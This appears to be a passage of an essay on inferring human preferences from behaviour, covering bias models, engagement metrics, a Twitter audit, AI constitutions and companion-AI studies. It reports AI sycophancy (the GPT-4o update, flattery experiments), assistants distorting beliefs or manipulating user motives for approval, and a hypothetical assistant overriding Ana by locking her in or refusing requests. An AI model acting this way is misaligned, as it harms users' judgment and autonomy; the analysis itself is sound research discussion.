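Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must assume something about how people turn preferences into choices. Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption, treats bad choices as random errors. This works for occasional slips, but someone who gives in to the same temptation two evenings in three will look like someone who prefers giving in.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers preferences while allowing for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and impatience. It models impatience as *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, 100 dollars now beats 110 dollars tomorrow by 100 to 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days beats 100 dollars in 30 days by about 3.44 to 3.23, so a person who now plans to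 wait for the 110 dollars will change their mind on day 30.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a donut store, and she goes into the store. Alice is *naive*, because she did not foresee how tempting the donuts would be at close range. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. The program infers from Alice's path that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café a little more than the donuts. A naive Alice would not have set out for the café if she valued it less than the donuts, or given in to the donuts if she valued it much more.

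The program then analysed three trips by one person, two to the donut store and one the long way round to the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a model that left out impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% said the café, which is close to an even split, with a margin of error of seven points. A separate experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people who had already seen signs that someone preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's.

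Ana also gives in two times out of three, and her delivery blocker resembles Beth's detour. On these assumptions, she may well prefer to abstain. But agreement between the program and human judges shows only that they share assumptions about temptation. The program defines a person's real preference as the value of each option *before* discounting, so its designers had already decided that impatience is an error and not a taste.

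A gym example in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows why that decision is hard to avoid. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30, each one step after the last. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a value t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Whether the best plan for this person includes exercise depends on whether it is judged before or after joining. Skalse and Abate also prove that even an observer who knows how such a person discounts the future generally can't identify the best policy from behaviour.

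### Learning the errors, and getting them wrong

A program could try to learn what kind of error a person makes instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this is appealing with a student who allows two weeks for a paper, runs late and misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

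Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also needed to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that researchers already know the person's goals in some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network imitated planning so inexactly that it lost more than it gained. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a more direct method that learns to infer rewards from behaviour with any kind of error. It still needs training examples with known rewards, so someone has to determine what people wanted in those cases.

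A program that infers what people want from their behaviour can go badly wrong if it makes false assumptions about how they choose. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every irrational person as if they only made random mistakes harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a poor reward nearby. A program that assumed random mistakes concluded that the better, distant reward could not be worth much more. A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. If Ana buys wine because the shop has run out of juice, a program that thinks juice was on the shelf will count the purchase as evidence that she prefers wine. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the extreme case, a program with this kind of false belief learns the opposite of the person's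 real preferences.

It is less clear whether a *nearly* correct model of human error is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward, but only with a bias contrived to have this effect. Under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the average error in the model. The condition roughly excludes people who prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Tests with simulated and real people supported this more optimistic result. However, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume that the data single out one true reward, so their results do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

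Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in another 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For all the standard models, even a tiny mistake about a person's discount rate, or about the effects of their actions, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst-case result, while the hopeful result of Hong and colleagues is an average under favourable conditions, so both can be correct. Better models of human error will probably help in ordinary cases without ever guaranteeing a correct inference.

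According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), misjudging how random a person's choices are only rescales the estimate of their preferences. In Ana's case, doubling β from 1 to 2 shrinks the estimated gap in favour of drinking from 0.69 to 0.35 but does not reverse it. But if a person is slightly mistaken about their own objective, the estimate is biased however many demonstrations the observer sees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like. If an observer knows only that someone's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but can't learn how much better it is than the others. To learn that, the observer needs a more specific assumption about how the person chooses.

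In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers can influence people to express preferences the way a program assumes they do. Success would make people's answers easier to interpret, but it would not show that the program's assumption was true of them before they were influenced.

### Looking inside the brain

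The theorem concerns behaviour, so a natural reply is to look at what produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, also called Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win.

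Alice makes the same choice in both cases but calculates it differently. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Anyone who could read the program in her head could tell the two cases apart, provided the part labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning.

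Observing a brain's computations does not reveal what they represent. Suppose an observer finds that Alice, while playing poker, computes a number from the cards and calls when it is high. The number could be her estimate of the chance that she will win, in which case she wants to win. It could also be a badly mistaken estimate of the chance that she will lose, in which case she wants to lose. The second reading is silly, but the observer rejects it by assuming that people's beliefs are usually roughly right, and that assumption does not come from observing the circuit.

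Data from Ana's brain would also fit more than one account of what she wants. Suppose a perfect brain scan confirmed the values that the earlier model assigned to her model-based, model-free and Pavlovian systems. One neuroscientist calls the model-based value her preference and the other two interference. Another calls the total her preference and finds no interference. A third calls the whole mechanism a habit. They agree about every neuron, but their interpretations match three different rows of the table.

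Brain data is still useful when the choice between labels depends on a fact. A scan might show whether the shop changes Ana's forecast of her enjoyment or only her craving, which matters in Bernheim and Rangel's theory. But no scan could confirm their rule that choices based on bad forecasts do not count. Even Ku's program, which starts with complete knowledge of the brain, needs a principle of charity to select a decision algorithm.

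It is an open question how many such rules an observer needs. Armstrong (2020) contrasts two possibilities in *Learning human preferences*. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and a program uses them to interpret everything people have written about biases and preferences. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences share so much machinery that a few examples are not enough to tell them apart, so the program would sort the labelled cases correctly but get new ones wrong. Armstrong thinks, for example, that being willing to pay more after seeing a high number is formally very similar to having a taste.

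The optimistic possibility seems more likely for cases where people agree, since human writing contains many examples of them. It helps less with Ana's case, because people who know addiction well still disagree about whether her craving is a preference.

### Self-report as evidence of mistakes

Ana could tell the observer which evenings were mistakes. A reader of Armstrong's essay similarly proposed that a program compare what people do with what they approve of. If their beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must come from bias. For example, people discount the future less when they state preferences than when they act, so the comparison could reveal their impatience.

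The comparison shows that there is a bias, but not where it is. Ana approves of stopping on 30 mornings and drinks on 20 evenings. Someone who trusts her approval will say that temptation distorts her choices in the evenings, while Caplan would say that the wish to sound respectable distorts what she says in the mornings. Speech is also behaviour, so her policy already includes it. If we add a reward for saying "I want to stop" to the rational pair in the table, the pair will fit her vows as perfectly as it fits her drinking.

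Using a person's words as evidence of what she wants requires an assumption about when those words are true. Suppose she says that last Tuesday's drink was a mistake. If embarrassment would make contented drinkers say this as often as people who wanted to abstain, her remark is no evidence that she wanted to abstain.

The experiments on self-knowledge only partly support such an assumption. Morris and colleagues checked people's reports against their choices, which gives good evidence that the two usually agree about homes but can't show which to believe when they conflict.

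Self-report is the most practical of the three responses because it requires only a modest assumption and people already rely on it. Most of us accept a calm friend's word that last night was a mistake unless we have a reason to doubt it. An assistant could do the same, checking for specific reasons for doubt, such as a sister in the room.

### Preferences need a rule

None of this shows that people lack preferences. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann, who make this point, call these *normative assumptions*. An observer who has one can learn a great deal about Ana from data.

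Each side in the dispute about real preferences proposes such an assumption. A defender of actual choice assumes the planner is rational, so whatever makes Ana drink after passing the shop belongs in her reward. A defender of considered judgment puts only the desires she endorses in the reward and assigns her craving to the planner. The idealised view assigns her ignorance to the planner too. Someone who trusts the brain's valuations reads the reward directly from them. On whole-person theories, the craving counts as part of the reward to the extent that it fits the rest of her, and a compromise gives each part of her mind some weight in the reward. Armstrong's later synthesis openly includes assumptions of this kind. Bernheim and Rangel avoid deciding which of two conflicting choices was the mistake, but they too need a rule about which features of a situation to ignore.

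These rules all fit the data, but some are better than others. Nobody who understands the word "want" would accept the perverse version of Ana, who longs for wine every night and fights her own wishes by buying a blocker. People can test the more serious rules against cases they feel sure about, check them for consistency, and ask whether they give the wrong people power over Ana. The arguments have to be of this kind because two people who accept every fact about her behaviour and her brain may still apply different rules.

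Choosing a rule also does not settle how far a helper may go. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that maximised an irrational person's reward would take control away from that person. If Ana's assistant treats her as weak-willed, it could get the highest score by locking her in on the evenings when she would pass the shop. The reward in the table leaves out any wish to run her own life, and an assistant that relied on it would not detect the omission.

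## What systems built on clicks, ratings, interviews and considered wishes have shown

Companies that build feeds and AI assistants have to decide what counts as a person's preference before anyone has agreed on the answer. In practice, they decide this when they choose what data to collect. A video app that maximises viewing time treats people's choices as their preferences, while an assistant that learns from thumbs-up ratings relies on what people approve of at the moment. Other systems interview people or ask them to reflect first. Researchers have tested each approach with real people, although some of the tests are small.

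### Clicks and viewing time

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform whose only goal is to please its users can still serve them badly. They compare it to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In the paper's model, the platform can measure how long people stay but not how much they value the visit.

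Each user in the model has a patient system and an impulsive one. The patient system decides whether to open the app, and the user then goes through items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the patient system until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes. The impulsive system wants another item with probability p, and when it does, the user continues without considering whether to leave. The expected length and value of a session are

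length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the patient system wants. The second covers the items the user goes through after the patient system has had enough. These give it nothing, and each takes up time worth W. If the expected value is negative, the patient system doesn't open the app.

Suppose Ana watches short videos, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The company makes the videos harder to resist but no better.

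| Chance that impulse keeps her watching (p) | Videos per session | Value to her patient system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

The company sees her sessions double in length and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the level of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of zero.

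Longer sessions can also mean that Ana is better off. If the company instead made the videos interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with p at 0, she would again watch ten videos, and they would be worth 10 to her. The company can't tell these two cases apart from the length of her sessions alone. Both changes can also happen together, since videos that are hard to resist are often more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 to 2 + p, the value to Ana grows until p is about 0.55, then falls to zero at about 0.9.

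The model assumes that the patient system's preferences are the person's actual ones. A defender of actual choice could object that it gives no weight to whatever the impulsive system gets from the extra videos. So the model can't show that long sessions are bad for Ana, but it shows that a company that thinks her patient system matters learns little from viewing time. Her decision to open the app would be better evidence, because in the model the patient system makes it. That evidence is weaker in practice, because real people often open apps on impulse too.

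### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a real feed gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

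Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets than when they see the most recent ones. In the audit, people valued the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent tweets, and they valued its political tweets 0.18 less than the recent political ones. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and they left people feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17).

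Engagement and stated preference therefore partly agreed. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones the algorithm had chosen, and the clear conflict was over political tweets. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that engagement is a good guide for some kinds of content and a bad one for others.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When people say what they want to see, they may sincerely want to see their opponents insulted.

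When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a great deal without this side effect. But this rule serves an aim the users had not stated. The pool was also small, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. Answering yes, no or "indifferent" after reading a tweet is a quick reaction, so it is weaker evidence of what someone would endorse after reflection.

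### Approval in the moment

Developers commonly train AI assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

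OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The new model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

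OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But it shows that a company can measure approval correctly and still misjudge what its users want. OpenAI promised in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Controlled experiments separate the effect of flattery from the other changes in an update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering AI or one more willing to disagree. After eight rounds, those with the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were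 about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers 9% higher in quality. In another experiment, telling people that a human had written the advice did not change its effect on their judgment.

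It is harder to tell whether flattery served these people worse. In the experiments with invented conflicts, a large online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's attitudes straight after the conversation, but did not ask weeks later whether they regretted it. The experiments therefore show that people favour an adviser who makes them more sure of themselves, whether or not that confidence is justified.

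In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, without reading them themselves. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

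In about 50 cases, people had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message the AI had written or helped write. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs with the AI's help still rated the conversation highly, and most expressed no regret.

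Ratings can reflect a harm that people notice before they rate the conversation. They are least useful when people notice the harm late or never, as is usual with false beliefs. The comparison is observational, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI, in which case their approval would be a fair sign of what they want.

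They then tested a *preference model*, a program that learns from human judgments to score answers during training, which was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest changed the share of risky answers little. Training on such a model may therefore be safer than training directly on thumbs-up ratings, but it did not reliably remove the problem.

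### Models built from interviews and from choices

A system can also try to learn about a person through a long interview. In a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their answers.

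The repeat survey is a sensible standard, because no model should be expected to predict people's answers better than they can repeat them. But these are predictions of what people *say*. A model built from an interview with Ana might predict all 30 of her morning statements but not that she drinks after passing the shop, unless she had mentioned it. The models were less accurate at predicting how people would divide money in economic games than at predicting their survey answers.

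Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on choices instead. They further trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, usually better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. It could also predict choices in a version of the two-step gambling task with a new cover story.

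Centaur learns something close to a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so it doesn't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. In most of the experiments, the researchers set the goal, such as winning points, so the data contain little about what people would choose to pursue in their own lives.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with the same people's ratings of AI answers, using a public dataset called PRISM. Participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as accuracy and creativity, then asked several models questions and rated the replies. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 replies.

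Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. People who said they cared more about a quality favoured models that other users had found strong in it, but not replies that scored higher on a measure of the same quality calculated from the text. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, layout and whether the AI refused a request, were at least as closely related to the ratings as these calculated measures.

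People may know their own preferences better than this result first suggests. When someone says they value creativity, they probably mean replies that strike them as creative, which a formula that counts features of the text may miss. Morris and colleagues found that people could report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to a home's size or kitchen, which are easier to measure than creativity.

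Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. An assistant may therefore learn more from Ana's remark that last night's reply was too long than from how she ranks accuracy against creativity.

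Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a person helps predict which reply they will choose. The best use of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. PRISM-X, a 2026 follow-up, brought back 530 of the participants two years later and also found that training a model on one person's preferences added little. People did differ in lasting ways, such as how much they liked long answers, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, which is too little data to measure such differences well. A two-hour interview may therefore be more useful than six short chats, although the studies predicted different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

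People can also misreport what makes them want an AI's help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with emails, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how much they want to avoid effort, partly because urgency sounds more professional. This resembles Caplan's explanation of why drinkers say they want to stop. An assistant could still learn from people's choices which emails to offer to write.

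### Asking people to reflect first

Surveys and ratings usually assume that people already have a preference to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) assumes instead that people often form preferences while thinking about examples. It describes a system that helps a person do this in conversation, then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on that person's behalf.

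In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples in orchards, some of which belonged to others. The system grouped recordings of the character's behaviour and showed each person a typical one from each group. The person explained what was or wasn't respectful about it. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the person replied. For example, someone who had objected only to taking apples from someone else's orchard might decide that blocking a neighbour's path mattered too.

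Next, the system looked for the cases it was least sure about. It measured its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The system's uncertainty was 0.9 when it gave probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 when it gave 0.95 and 0.05. It selected the case with the highest uncertainty for its question, since that answer would probably be the most informative. Afterwards each person labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers compared these labels with the system's predictions. A second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should protect.

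The system's predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system that did not ask people to reflect. People also disagreed considerably about what counted as respectful, so one shared definition would have served some of them badly. But all 30 participants came from one university, and the cases were far simpler than the choices in Ana's life.

People labelled the 50 cases after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced them. If it suggested that blocking a path might matter, and a person then began to take that into account, it would predict that person's labels correctly without having found a preference they already held. On the reflective view, this change may be an improvement, provided the person was free to reject the suggestion. Researchers could separate influence from discovery by having people label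 some cases before the conversation and again a few weeks later.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that how a system stores what it learns about people is also part of the problem. A ranking that puts work before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from other people. A ranking can also include addictions, fads and deep commitments without distinguishing between them. Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out distorted choices, but deciding which choices are distorted takes a judgment that the ranking doesn't contain.

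Some developers instead describe values in ordinary language, for example in a written list of principles for an AI. Edelman and colleagues find this too loose, because a slogan and a considered value can look alike in writing. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record what a person cares about, why it matters to them and how it relates to their other values. Someone who asks an assistant about health might want energy and joy but care little about living as long as possible. With a thick model, the assistant could look for this difference before giving advice.

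A thick model of Ana might record that she values sobriety because she wants to be reliable for her sister, and that she values evenings with friends because she feels known by them. The assistant could then see that a dinner without wine serves both values. It could also notice if sobriety stopped helping her be reliable for her sister, which a bare ranking would not reveal.

But somebody has to decide what may count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what they say. Still, a grammar that classed Ana's enjoyment of wine as a mere taste would already favour one side of her conflict. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so the case for them rests mainly on the faults of the alternatives.

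### What developers ask of their assistants

The largest developers have written down how their assistants should handle conflicts between a request and the user's longer-term aims. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should consider not only the immediate request but also the goal behind it, the standards the user would expect an answer to meet, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. Anthropic does not want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should act differently if they have said that they want to improve.

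This is close to the idealised view, but it limits how far Claude may go. The constitution also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Anthropic generally wants Claude to lean towards that person's freedom to choose.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives similar guidance. The Spec explicitly discourages flattery, as OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o update. Under the 2025 versions, an assistant should point out when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, without dwelling on it, and leave the final decision to the user. If Ana had told such an assistant about her resolution and then asked for wine at seven, it could remind her once and then place the order.

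Under both policies, the assistant therefore uses reflection to decide what to *mention*, but gives the present request much more weight in deciding what to *do*. This is sensible when Ana's preferences are uncertain, because a needless reminder only wastes a few seconds of her time, while a needless refusal takes a decision away from her. Neither policy clearly settles what the assistant should do about Ana's delivery blocker.

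These documents describe what the companies intend, and their products may behave differently. OpenAI released its flattering update even though the Spec discouraged flattery. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place before Anthropic published the 2026 constitution, so their results can't show whether it has made a difference.

### The risk of paternalism

A developer that stops trusting clicks and ratings has to trust something else, often its own judgment. OpenAI later concluded that it should have listened to a few expert testers over the users who liked the new model. That conclusion is easy to defend here, because the model was encouraging harmful behaviour and the company's concerns after the release drew partly on user feedback. But the same reasoning could justify removing anything that users enjoy and experts dislike.

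Sharma and colleagues warn of the opposite danger. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI disempowers users when it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even with good intentions. By this standard, an assistant that refuses to write Ana's difficult message to her sister, because Ana might regret it, could be as disempowering as one that writes every message for her. The assistant would do better to ask Ana what she wants her sister to understand, then help her write the message.

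This approach has limits. Some of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study were in acute crisis, and for them the researchers put immediate safety ahead of independence. The researchers also found that people often ask an AI directly what to do and seldom push back against the answer. An assistant that always asked users what they thought instead of answering would frustrate someone who had good reason to want advice.

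Another way to limit paternalism is to let people choose in advance how an assistant treats them. Several companies already let users pick a warmer or more businesslike personality. Ana could ask her assistant in the morning to remind her of her resolution that evening, and nobody else would have to judge which of her wishes is real. But the personality she chooses may affect what she wants later.

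### Systems that change what people want

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,534 British adults. They altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from distant to friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. In the main experiment, 2,028 people talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The others had a single conversation and returned a month later.

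In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. A company that tested both only on the first day would greatly overestimate how much more people would like the friendly one over time.

Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. People who had talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and the difference widened over the month. Their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger. Yet the friendlier versions did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

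This resembles the separation of wanting and liking that Berridge and Robinson found in addiction, but is much milder. About 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would show this pattern. They measured wanting by how sad people were at the end of a conversation, which is weaker evidence of dependence than craving would be. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Twice as many people showed a healthier pattern, in which wanting and liking rose together.

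The change in demand matters for anyone who learns preferences from behaviour. If Kirk and colleagues are right, a company could release a friendly assistant, observe a month later that more people wanted AI companionship, and conclude that it had met a need that its own product had partly created. Kulveit's invented assistant deliberately changed its user's motives to win approval, but a product can also change what people want without anyone intending it. Milli and colleagues mention a similar problem on Twitter, where the algorithm influences which accounts people follow, so even a feed of the most recent tweets partly reflects the algorithm's earlier suggestions.

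Much less exposure can affect an immediate choice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger for the next such conversation, and the shift occurred even in people who had not initially wanted an AI. The effect may not last, since Kirk and colleagues found that one conversation with a friendly AI had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later.

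A change of this kind can come from learning rather than manipulation. The people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, so they may have learned something about it. The changes over four weeks are harder to explain as learning, because people's interest in AI companionship rose even though they enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood.

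Suppose Ana's assistant began talking to her on lonely evenings, and she gradually asked for these conversations more often and phoned her friends less. A record of her requests would look like growing satisfaction. To find out whether she was more satisfied, the developer would also have to ask how much she enjoyed the conversations and whether she felt less lonely, and compare her answers with those of similar people who had never used the feature.
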